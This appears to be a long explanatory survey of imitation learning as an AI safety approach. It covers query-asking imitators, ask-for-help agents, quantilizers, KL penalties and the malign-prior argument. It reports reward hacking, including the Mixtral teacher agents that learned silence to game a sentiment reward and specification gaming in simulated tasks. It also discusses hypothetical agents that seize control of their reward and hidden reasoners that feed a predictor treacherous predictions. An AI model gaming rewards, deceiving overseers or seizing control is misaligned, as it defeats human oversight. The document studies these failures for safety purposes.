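Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem on unlikely events by combining the factors of 1 + θ with the limit on queries. This limit holds only on average, so a rare event might happen mostly in runs where the imitator makes unusually many queries. The smaller the event's probability, the more unusual those runs could be, which is why the bound shrinks only with the logarithm of p.

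### No list of dangers

The theorem on unlikely events applies to any event that one can describe in terms of the imitator's actions and observations, including dangers that no designer has thought of.

Earlier guarantees for imitators assumed a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a theorem keeps the imitator's average loss within 0.01 of the human's. The probability of an accident with the maximum loss could rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred without breaking the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues argued that such a change should worry people far more than a rise from 1% to 2%. People live with many events that have a one in ten chance, but they keep most devastating events well below 1%, and there may be an arbitrarily good reason why a human never does something. Their theorem compares probabilities, so it doesn't need a measure of how bad each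 outcome is.

### What the numbers allow

In the simulated travel agency, there are 17 possible actions, including doing nothing. With equal weights on all 531,441 models and α at 10⁻¹⁴, S is

17 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) × 10⁴², or about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The sum of cubes cannot exceed 32,768 over a run of 32,768 steps, so the bound ruled nothing out. Raising α to w would remove the guarantee about the true model and still leave the bound S at about 3 × 10²⁵. The guarantee about the top set is much better. With the α that Cohen and colleagues used, the true model has at most about a 1 in 190 million chance of ever dropping out of that set.

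The bounds are also weak in much smaller problems. With two actions, α = 0.01 and w = 0.1, S is 504 million. The proof limits the expected share of steps with a query to ∛(S/t). This limit exceeds 100%, and so has no effect, until the imitator has made 504 million decisions, which takes about 16 years at one decision per second. It falls to 10% after about 16,000 years.

Suppose the designers of this imitator want q, the chance of some disaster while the true model stays in the top set, to be below 1%. The table shows how unlikely the disaster has to be with the human in charge. The last column uses a cruder bound, that q is at most 2ᵗp, which holds because θ is at most 1 and so each step can at most double a history's probability.

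| Steps | p required by the theorem | p required by the doubling argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e⁻³⁷⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁶ | 0.005 |
| 10 | about 10⁻⁷⁴⁵⁰ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁰⁰ | about 10⁻³² |

For one step, the theorem requires a probability far smaller than anyone could measure or estimate, while the doubling argument requires only 0.5%. The inequality behind the doubling argument appears in Cohen and colleagues' proof. In this example, it gives the better result until about 150 billion steps, by which point both required probabilities are unrealistically small.

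The theorem on KL divergence is just as loose at the start. It allows a divergence of about 980 nats on the first step. But whenever the true model is in the top set, the limit of 1 + θ keeps the divergence between the two choices of action below ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The actual divergence at the amber light was about 0.002 nats.

These are worst-case bounds, so they don't show that the imitator behaves badly. Cohen and colleagues called the dependence on α unfortunate and didn't know whether a better proof could reduce it. They did show that an imitator can converge to a human's behavior without ever restarting, which earlier theory gave little reason to expect. A designer would need another way to estimate the risk over the next year of operation.

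### Choosing the cutoff

Lowering α makes the true model less likely to drop out, but it weakens every bound that contains S. The trade-off for two actions and w = 0.1 is as follows.

| α | Greatest chance that the true model ever drops out | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.001 | 1% | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

The values in the middle column affect safety directly, because the theorem on unlikely events covers only runs in which the true model stays. The total chance of a disaster is at most q + α/w. With α = 0.01, the theorems can't guarantee a chance below 10%, however careful the human is. To guarantee a chance below one in a million, designers would need an α below 10⁻⁷, and S would be at least 5 × 10²³.

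They also have to know roughly what w is. This is manageable with half a million models of equal weight, but the list might instead contain computer programs, with each additional bit of length halving a program's weight. If the true model takes 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of code), its weight w is about 10⁻³⁰¹. With two actions and an α a thousand times smaller than w, S is about 10¹²¹⁵. A program that described a person would surely be far longer than 1,000 bits.

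By comparison, when a predictor averages all its models and sees every outcome, the bound on its total error usually grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For the 1,000-bit program, that logarithm is about 693. Because the asking imitator is more cautious, its bound grows with the fourth power of 1/w when designers keep α in proportion to w.

Cohen and colleagues argued informally for a partial remedy. The human could choose every action at first, and the designers could then use the resulting weights as the starting weights. If each of her actions halves the weight of the false models, 19 actions raise the true model's weight in the travel agency from 1/531,441 to about one half. Setting α to 0.001 would then reduce S to about 10¹².

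Observing the demonstrator helps much less if the false models nearly always agree with the true one. Suppose one of them goes wrong only on the first day of the year, another only on the second, and so on. Each day rules out only one false model, so the true model's weight hardly rises. No amount of ordinary observation would rule out a model that predicts a plant operator perfectly except in a kind of emergency that hasn't happened yet.

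### When the list lacks the true demonstrator

All five theorems assume realizability, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that in many settings this is not feasible.

The amber light example shows how the imitator can settle on a wrong model. Suppose the human brakes 80% of the time, while model A puts the probability at 90% and model B at 70%. Once she has braked during a query, only A and B remain. Her answers then favor A after a run of braking and B after a run of driving on, and sooner or later one of the two falls below the cutoff. With only one model left, there is no disagreement, so θ becomes zero. The imitator never queries her again, and because it learns only from queries, it never discovers that the remaining model is wrong.

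If B survives, the car drives on at 30% of amber lights, compared with 20% for the human. This excess compounds, so the car is about 58 times as likely as the human to drive on at ten amber lights in a row, even though the factor of 1 + θ would have allowed no increase. A list with finer gradations would help, but an imitator that drove on 21% of the time would still be about 130 times as likely as the human to drive on at 100 lights in a row.

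Cohen and colleagues thought it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes a particular disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it too. They did not prove this, and they hoped that others would relax the assumption.

Some later work also does this in other settings. For example, *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies imitators that can decline to continue, allows the expert to lie outside a finite class of policies. Its guarantee weakens gradually as a quantity Δ grows. Each policy in the class has some probability of departing from the expert at least once during a task, measured in whichever of two environments makes it higher. Δ is the lowest of these probabilities.

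This is encouraging for short tasks. If the closest policy has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of differing from the expert at each step, Δ is about 10% for a task of 1,000 steps. For 100,000 steps it is almost 100%, so Δ is of little use for an imitator that never restarts. The analysis also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, which excludes the driver at the amber light.

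Other results suggest that no general remedy exists. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers learners that can ask an expert for feedback but must find a nearly optimal policy in a class that doesn't contain the expert. For tasks of H steps with two actions per step, it constructs classes of up to 2ᴴ policies where the number of queries any successful algorithm must make, either to the expert or to a simulator, is proportional to the size of the class. With 30 steps, that can mean about a billion queries. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) applies this kind of limit to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. Without some assumed structure in the environment, access to an expert who answers questions isn't enough to make learning efficient.

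A more modest approach replaces realizability with a weaker condition. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies learning how an environment works rather than how a person acts, allows every candidate model to be wrong if one is more accurate than all the others by a fixed margin in every situation. An equivalent condition for imitation would fail at the amber light, where A and B are both wrong by ten percentage points. It would probably fail for most models of people too, since one model may predict a driver better in town and another on the motorway.

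None of these results extends the theorem on unlikely events to an imitator that runs continuously without resets and whose list of candidate models does not include the human it imitates.

### When it matters who chose the action

The theorems on KL divergence and unlikely events also require an assumption that Cohen and colleagues called fairness. It means that the world responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the human chose it, and that the human's behavior doesn't depend on which earlier choices were hers. The other three theorems don't need this assumption.

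Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. If a client cancels whenever she learns that a machine wrote to her, the machine will lose her even if it copies the sales representative's emails perfectly. Cohen and colleagues remarked that it is unclear what imitation accomplishes in such a world.

The requirement on the human may be harder to meet. A driver whose car hasn't consulted her for an hour may be looking at her phone when the light turns amber, whereas she would be watching the road if she were making every decision herself. The theorem compares the imitator with the attentive driver, but the inattentive one answers the imitator's questions. The imitator's designers want queries to become rarer, and as they do, this difference is likely to grow.

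Asking can also change the situation. If the car needs two seconds to get an answer, it is two seconds closer to the junction by the time the answer arrives. Fairness requires that events unfold as if the query had taken no time.

### Bounding the chance of catastrophe instead

Plaut and colleagues proved guarantees for agents that ask for help. These guarantees don't require the agent to resemble the human in ways that affect neither safety nor reward. The table compares them with the theorems of Cohen and colleagues.

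| | Cohen and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues, on catastrophe | Plaut and colleagues, on irreversible dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bound covers | The probability of any event | Total extra risk of catastrophe | Total lost reward |
| The human's policy | On a known list; may be partly random | In a known, learnable class; not random | In a known, learnable class; not random |
| What carries over between situations | Whatever the models predict | Advice given in nearby situations | Advice given in nearby situations |
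| Growth of queries over T steps | T to the power 2/3 | T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2) | T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) |

Here n is the number of variables that describe a situation. In the later paper, queries grow at the same rate as lost reward. In the first paper, the growth rate for a million steps gives about 100,000 queries if n is 1 and 720,000 if n is 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. Cohen and colleagues' growth rate is lower and doesn't depend on n, but their constant is enormous, so neither approach is guaranteed to leave the human much free time in a complicated world.

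To prove that asking less and less often is unsafe in general, Plaut and colleagues divided the numbers from 0 to 1 into equal sections and gave each section its own correct action, unrelated to its neighbors'. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous, and least dangerous near the edges of a section, so the assumption about nearby situations holds.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the danger changes as fast as L = 1 allows, and the agent asks for help in a tenth of the sections. Over a million steps it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or 1 in 77,000, whereas the human would certainly avoid it.

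Plaut and colleagues rule out this construction by requiring the policy class to have a finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. With the VC dimension, they also require that the situations not be too concentrated in a few places. The class may be infinite, and the agent needs no starting weight for the true policy. But the true policy must be in the class, so this work still assumes realizability.

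In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues described an agent whose safety comes from making few mistakes and keeping each one small. It asks the human at a small, randomly chosen fraction of steps, which teaches it what the human does. It also asks whenever the nearest situation in which the human took the proposed action is more than ε away. The loss from any mistake it makes without asking is therefore at most Lε.

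With one number per situation, a million steps and L = 1, the agent asks at random about 3% of the time and ε is 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 32 mistakes with a risk of at most 0.001 each, so the total extra risk is about 3%. Because it asks at random, the agent also never stops receiving evidence, unlike the imitator at the amber light with only one model left.

T is the length of run for which the designers set up the agent. The total extra risk goes to zero as T grows, because an agent set up for a longer run requires closer matches before it acts alone. Within any single run, risk can still only accumulate as the agent acts.

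Like Cohen and colleagues' imitator, this agent does not need a list of dangers. It never observes how close it came to a catastrophe, so its behavior does not depend on how catastrophe is defined. A single run therefore satisfies the bound for every definition under which advice carries over to nearby situations.

The result about reward follows from the same property. An agent can lose reward by reaching worse situations than the human would have, or by choosing worse actions in the situations it reaches. Plaut and colleagues showed that the guarantee against catastrophe limits both losses. If the total extra risk is at most r for every admissible definition of catastrophe, the agent loses at most (T + 1) × r in reward over T steps. If r is 3%, for example, the agent could lose up to 3% of the greatest possible reward.

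Plaut and colleagues didn't consider their algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, and they described that as a major open problem. Their assumption about nearby advice, which they called local generalization, also depends on how one describes a situation. If a spot on an X-ray becomes much more dangerous above 3 millimeters, a doctor should respond very differently to spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters, even though they are almost the same size.

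Both approaches rely on a capable human who can answer at any time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the human with an option to do nothing. At each step the agent either does nothing or follows a fixed baseline policy, and a bad choice can do unlimited damage. An agent that always tries the policy on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. If inputs are independent draws from one distribution, a cautious agent's average loss per step can approach zero, though again the bound is useful mainly when few numbers describe each input. If every new input is far from all the earlier ones, no agent can achieve this, because it has no safe way to find out where the policy works. The approach also works only if doing nothing is safe, which may be true for a program that sends sales emails but not for a car approaching a junction.

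## Using a copy of the human to restrain reinforcement learning

An agent that only does what a person would do can't be much better at a task than that person, and an agent that stops whenever it is unsure may achieve even less. Several researchers have therefore proposed a compromise in which the agent searches for actions that earn a high score, as a reinforcement learner does, but has to stay close to a policy that resembles a human's. The score could then be somewhat wrong without leading to disaster.

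### Sampling from the best of what a person might do

Jessica Taylor proposed a design of this kind called the quantilizer. A quantilizer, as described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts from a base distribution over actions, such as all the actions a person might take, each weighted by how likely she is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

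Suppose the task is to make money on the stock market and q is 0.01. A machine that maximizes profit might choose a scheme that crashes the market. The quantilizer picks from the most profitable 1% of what a human trader might do, and few traders would attempt such a scheme.

If D(a) is the probability that the human takes action a, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

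Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

The top actions have a total probability of q under the base distribution, and the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q so that they sum to one. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the human. With q = 0.01, a disaster that the human would cause once in a million decisions happens at most once in ten thousand, and the quantilizer causes at most 100 times as much harm on average as the human would.

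Ryan Carey objected that a maximizer will find the rare actions its model rates far too highly. Quantilization partly answers this objection, because a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely to take such an action as the copy of the human is.

MIRI also considered the objection that an agent that settles for a good enough result might get it by building a maximizer. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximizer has a low probability under the base distribution.

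The choice of q is a compromise between a higher score and more risk. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divided true performance into the score that designers can measure and a hidden part that they can't. If the hidden costs of the human's actions average k, those of a quantilizer average at most k/q. Suppose the human scores 5 on average, with hidden costs of 0.2. If her best tenth of actions score 8 and her best hundredth score 9, the guaranteed performance is

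- 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 for plain imitation;
- 8 − 2 = 6 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1;
- 9 − 20 = −11 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

This guarantee requires a limit on how good the hidden effects can be. Otherwise large hidden benefits from some of the human's actions could cancel large hidden harms from others, and her actions could be good on average even though the harms were large. Carey proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

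MIRI acknowledged that repeated decisions are another weakness. Suppose an accident requires three separate slips, and the human makes each one once in a thousand times. She would cause the accident once in a billion attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses each action separately could make each slip one time in ten, and so cause the accident once in a thousand attempts. If it instead ranks whole plans and chooses once, it would cause the accident at most once in ten million attempts, but it would have to compare plans for everything it will do.

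Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right, and a reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill. The score for a hopping robot rewarded leaning forward, so the learner leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept earning points. Quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human attempts did better than the reinforcement learners on all three tasks.

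But the quantilizers seldom did better than plain imitation. Only the one with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot task clearly outperformed an imitator, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The experiments therefore support quantilizing rather than maximizing a flawed score, but give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation.

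In an exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A designer can approximate one by drawing 1,000 actions from an imitator and choosing at random among the best ten. But this takes a lot of computation for each decision, and it uses the imitator's behavior as the base distribution instead of the human's.

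### Solving the problem while passing for human

*The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a forum post, describes a related scheme. Its author credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of a machine whose output looks like a human's, given that it also solves the problem. Armstrong's version involved emulating a whole human brain and using a complicated method to predict the future without changing it much.

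The post replaces these with two AI systems. The first looks for a solution that is more likely than not to satisfy a human judge, and tries to make it look like a person's work. The second has more computing power and estimates the probability that a person produced the solution. Because it learns only from correct human solutions, it doesn't penalize the first system for succeeding.

A commenter thought the requirement to solve the task was equivalent to quantilization. If a person would solve a problem in 1% of attempts, choosing only from her successful attempts makes any particular solution at most 100 times as likely, as a 0.01-quantilizer would. If she would solve it once in a billion attempts, the factor is a billion, which puts no useful limit on a one-in-a-million risk. The scheme therefore protects least on the problems where people would most want a more capable machine. The commenter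 suggested training on the human's successes where there are any, and using bootstrapping to go further.

### The penalty in language model training

Developers of language models have used a softer limit. They first train a model to predict text that people wrote, which amounts to behavioral cloning of the writers. This predictive model becomes the base policy, π₀. They then use reinforcement learning to find a policy π that maximizes

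expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the price of departing from the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective. It gives each reply y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is the reward for that reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

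Reward can make an unlikely reply likely, but a reply with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero however large its reward. Suppose a reply has a one-in-a-million probability under the base policy and earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. With β = 0.1, the exponential is about 22,000 and the reply's probability rises to about 2%. With β = 0.05, the exponential is about 485 million and the probability is 99.8%.

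A limit on KL divergence also protects against rare disasters much less well than a quantilizer does. The divergence of a 0.01-quantilizer from its base distribution is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent limited only by that same divergence can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 38%, while the quantilizer can raise it to at most one in ten thousand. KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely the agent makes each action, and doesn't cap the increase for any particular one.

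### What a careful predictor can't rule out

In practice, the base policy is only an imitator, trained to copy the people developers want the agent to resemble. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the limit that the penalty places on the agent, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Training the imitator keeps the divergence small with the human as P and the imitator as Q. The penalty keeps it small with the agent as P and the imitator as Q. Neither controls the divergence with the agent as P and the human as Q, which is the one that matters for safety.

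If a plant operator never pulls the emergency lever but the imitator occasionally does, an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator receives no penalty, even though its divergence from the operator is infinite.

Even a well-trained imitator can make errors. Suppose a Bayesian predictor has watched the operator for years, but never during an earthquake. One model predicts that she will follow her usual procedures in an earthquake. Another makes the same predictions until the first earthquake, then predicts that she will sit in silence for good. Both models fit the record equally well, so the record can't change their relative weights.

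Suppose simpler models start with more weight, with each additional bit of program halving it. If the strange model is ten bits longer than the ordinary one, it starts with 1/1,024 of the ordinary one's weight. When the first earthquake comes, the predictor gives permanent silence a probability of about 1/1,000. That is sensible for a predictor, since it will almost always be right to expect something else.

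An optimizer can exploit that small probability. If silence earns a high reward, the agent can choose it every time. When the predictor gives silence a probability of 1/1,000, choosing it with certainty incurs a penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The agent incurs this penalty only once, because after some silence the predictor shifts its weight to the model in which the operator stays silent, and further silence adds almost nothing. If each silent step had an independent probability of 1/1,000, the penalty for a hundred of them would be 691 nats.

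### The theorem on new situations

Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor whose list includes every computable model, weighted by length in the same way. Let U be the utility function that the agent optimizes, and let E be any event that happens for the first time. For any target v below the best expected utility available, by the predictor's own estimates, there is a policy that exceeds v. The proof limits this policy's total divergence from the predictor over the rest of its life to

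[K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d] × ln 2 nats.

Here K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far. The program needs vξ to determine when it can stop searching for a good policy. The constant d covers the planning code, which Cohen and colleagues considered short.

The proof works like the earthquake example. For every model of the human, the list contains a longer one that makes identical predictions until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. Nothing observed before E counts against these longer models, so some of the predictor's weight goes to models that do exactly what the optimizer would do. That share is larger when the event and the utility function can be described more concisely.

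The formula doesn't include the human's character, and it includes the amount of training data only indirectly. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so those that haven't take more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues showed that this number of bits grows extremely slowly. Even in a monotonous world, the trillionth step is an event that has never happened before, and "a trillion" takes very few bits to specify. An agent could imitate the human until then and save its whole budget for afterwards.

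The limit that matters is therefore the one on the total over the agent's lifetime. Suppose the additional code takes 1,000 bits, so the switch uses about 693 nats. Even a limit of 0.001 nats per action allows 1,000 nats over a million actions, which is more than enough for the switch.

This becomes dangerous if the agent can get nearly the maximum reward only by doing something terrible, such as taking control of how people reward it. Cohen and colleagues assumed such a setting and an agent clever enough to recognize the opportunity. The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy may fit within the budget, not that training would find it. Also, no computer can run the predictor exactly.

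Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. If the limit is 0.1, an agent can follow the human 90% of the time and the reward-maximizing plan the other 10%, even if the human would never do any part of that plan. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize expected utility, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the human.

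### The teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each reply from the student, a second program rated how positive the reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

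Mixtral also served as the teacher's base policy. Cohen and colleagues had tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but a low penalty stopped having an effect once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. They instead capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation. They trained three agents with a cap of 20 nats and four with a cap of 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

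With 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. This led the student to say nothing too, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agents used much of their budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. They also changed from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies and therefore more reward. With 10 nats, the agents moved towards the same behavior but couldn't always keep it up.

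Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

The budget of 20 nats averages less than 0.08 nats per token, which would be hard to notice in any one word. Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the average per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20.

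With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that its base policy does only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues found it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They inferred that the agents had moved further from the human writers than from Mixtral. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about how often such conversations appear in the training text, which they didn't count.

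The result supports the claim that an optimizer can push a predictive model into simple, unhuman behavior with little penalty. It doesn't test the whole theorem, which concerns behavior that is simple to describe because it maximizes the reward. Silence is simple to describe whatever the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged this gap and also acknowledged that both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to show the full failure.

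### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues proposed using the asking imitator as the base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any model in its top set assigns to it. Adding a strange model to the list can raise an average of the predictions, but it can't raise the minimum. In the earthquake example, if the true model gives silence a probability of zero, the minimum is also zero. The penalty for silence is then infinite, so no reward can offset it.

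If the true model is in the top set, the base policy never gives an action more probability than the human would. An agent within 10 nats of this base policy is therefore also within 10 nats of the human. Cohen and colleagues summarized the ordinary penalty as "don't do anything I wouldn't do" and their replacement as "don't do anything I mightn't do."

The minimums usually sum to less than one, so there may be no policy close to them. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the agent ask the human instead of choosing. Designers could give an interrupted run a utility of zero, which would encourage the agent to act whenever its budget allows. In an extreme case, the models in the top set agree on nothing, so the agent can never act alone.

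The proposal depends on the same conditions as the asking imitator, including that the list of models contains the true human. It also only limits KL divergence, so a disaster that the human causes one time in a million could still become common under a limit of a few nats. It firmly protects only against things the human would never do.

Nobody has tested it, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the minimum for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggested training several models and comparing their predictions, but were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. They expected such an agent to be "decently superhuman", but not to reach the highest performance reinforcement learning might allow.

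### How current systems mix imitation and reinforcement

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues wrote in a 2024 draft, and repeated in the version published at a 2025 conference, that all current cutting-edge language models are reinforcement learners with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive base policy. In June 2026, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* still called the penalized objective "standard".

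These statements show that the penalty was a familiar method, but not that every leading developer still used it. An outsider could not confirm that all of them did, because companies seldom publish the full training recipe for their best models. A developer can also keep the penalty but set β so low that it has little effect.

There is also no obvious way to say what share of a system's behavior comes from imitation, because the reward multiplies the base probabilities in the formula for the best policy. A reply needs some probability from the predictive model, and it may also need a high reward to become common. KL divergence measures how far reinforcement learning has moved a model, but not how much people would notice. The teacher's behavior changed almost completely with a divergence of 20 nats, whereas a change in word choice throughout a long conversation might produce a larger divergence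 and matter less.

This makes it hard to use today's systems as evidence about pure imitation. If one of them deceives a user, the cause might be deception in the text it learned to predict, a reward that favored deceptive answers, or an odd behavior that the predictive model gave some probability and reinforcement learning made common. Good behavior is just as hard to trace to imitation, since developers may have rewarded it.

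A fairer test would put the predictive model in the same situation before any reinforcement learning. If it deceives the user in one conversation in 1,000 and the finished system does so in half of them, reinforcement learning has made deception 500 times as common. The predictive model's result would still be imperfect evidence about Christiano's copycat or the asking imitator, because a model trained on text from millions of writers isn't a copy of one trusted person.

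## Whether an accurate copy could contain something unsafe

The guarantees for imitators concern how closely an imitator's actions match what the demonstrator would do, not how the imitator arrives at them. A network that acts like a plant operator might be following a model of her habits, or it might contain a process with some other aim that acts like her because this currently serves that aim. Nobody could tell which by watching the network on an ordinary day.

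An inner optimizer is a process inside a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. A model that imitates a person can hardly avoid having one, because people plan. Cohen accepted this and wanted imitation to produce an optimizer that is weak, cautious and a little lazy, as people are. Researchers disagree about whether the optimizer that training produces would keep those limits.

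In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter replied to six arguments that an advanced imitator might cause human extinction. Two came from Yudkowsky, and the others from Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Cohen and Hutter thought the burden of proof lay with the critics, because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person, which they considered a safe target. The paper contains no experiments.

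### A planner without the human's limits

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) starts from a flexible learning algorithm biased toward simple explanations. Given enough human decisions, the algorithm should infer that they come from planning, but it probably won't recover the planning process exactly. A person plans a few weeks or years ahead and wants only a limited amount of anything. The algorithm might infer a planner that looks ahead forever or has unlimited wants, since such a planner may be simpler to describe. An imitator built around that planner could have reasons the human lacked for gathering resources and avoiding interference.

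Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. Small mistakes might be harmless, and designers could restrict the learner to models that can't plan. That restriction would make the learner less useful, since an engineer's work consists largely of planning.

Cohen answered that ordinary human behavior rules out the powerful planner. If the plant operator were such a planner, she would have done something drastic to secure her goal, whatever it was. Suppose the powerful planner takes 20 fewer bits to describe than a human-like model, and so starts with about a million times the weight. Suppose also that the operator goes home on time with a job half done, which the human-like model gave a probability of 0.5 and the powerful planner gave 0.01. Each such decision cuts the powerful planner's advantage by a factor of 50. After four of them it has fallen behind, and after ten it trails by about 90 billion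 to one.

Cohen and Hutter added that a few perfectly planned actions in the record wouldn't change this, because a model in which the person plans perfectly in some situations and like a human in all others is more cumbersome than one in which she always plans like a human. They also thought Krueger's argument mixed two ideas of competence. An author who agonizes for hours over the wording of a paper is competent in the everyday sense, but she is clearly different from a machine that first takes over the world to make sure the paper turns out well.

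Krueger called the argument from human data a very good one, but he had in mind a neural network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce its error. He thought such networks learn partly through sudden general insights. A network might discover planning before it learned about the shortcuts and restrictions in human planning, and it would be dangerous in the meantime. Another participant feared that the first rough planner would have somewhat alien aims, and that further training would make it better at predicting people without correcting those aims.

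Cohen and Hutter answer such worries by arguing that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so an advanced learner will probably make any small change that leads to a better explanation. This argument describes where training should end up, so it depends on nearly perfect prediction and gives little reassurance if developers stop early or the network settles on a mediocre solution. However, a half-trained network can do little damage if its outputs go only to a scoring program, so Krueger's dangerous period matters most for systems that learn while they work.

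In the discussion below Krueger's post, a commenter hoped that a discriminator trained to tell the imitator from the human would catch the problem. If the discriminator had access to the imitator's internal states, the commenter reasoned, noticing a plan to seize the laboratory should be no harder than coming up with one. Krueger thought a discriminator that good was unrealistic for systems people might build in the coming decades.

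### Reasoners inside an ideal predictor

Christiano's argument concerns an ideal predictor, so better prediction doesn't answer it. Solomonoff induction considers every computable model, and some of the short ones may describe whole universes. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that can produce very rich patterns by switching on and off according to a few simple rules. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and work out that someone elsewhere is using a predictor that runs every program, including the one that describes their universe, and that they could influence this person through its predictions.

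Suppose the beings make their program's output match the record of the plant operator's actions. The predictor gives the program more and more weight because its predictions are always right. Then, on a day when a false prediction would benefit the beings, they output one, and an imitator that relies on the predictor acts on it.

In the comments on Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), Christiano and Cohen debated how likely this was. Christiano imagined a civilization discovering that a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) with only 22 states describes its physics. If the civilization had a 1% chance of attempting the scheme, this would add about 7 bits to the length of the explanation, which Christiano considered a small increase.

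Cohen replied that beings inside a program can't see which events in their world become output. In his example, the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁸, and the beings can't work out which is correct from anything they observe, however intelligent they are. Christiano answered that they could try many channels at once, such as star-sized structures or experiments at unprecedented energies. He added that an honest model has a similar problem, because it has to pick out one camera on Earth from everything in the universe. He thought more of the possible output rules would pick up a signal designed to be output than would pick up the camera's.

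Cohen and Hutter later replied that the beings must also choose which world to imitate, so they must draw from some distribution over worlds worth influencing. A simpler model could draw from that distribution directly, without the beings or their treachery. If describing the beings and their plan took 30 bits, the simpler model would have about a billion times as much weight. Cohen and Hutter added that if the story with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own world too.

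This reply is strong unless a civilization is the shortest way to specify which worlds are worth influencing. Cohen had told Christiano that his argument would ultimately need that claim, and neither of them could calculate the lengths of the specifications. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a separate doubt. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so beings inside a program couldn't run it or simulate anyone who does. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests, in the argument's favor, that each civilization that tried the scheme could run enough simulations to more than make up for any that never did.

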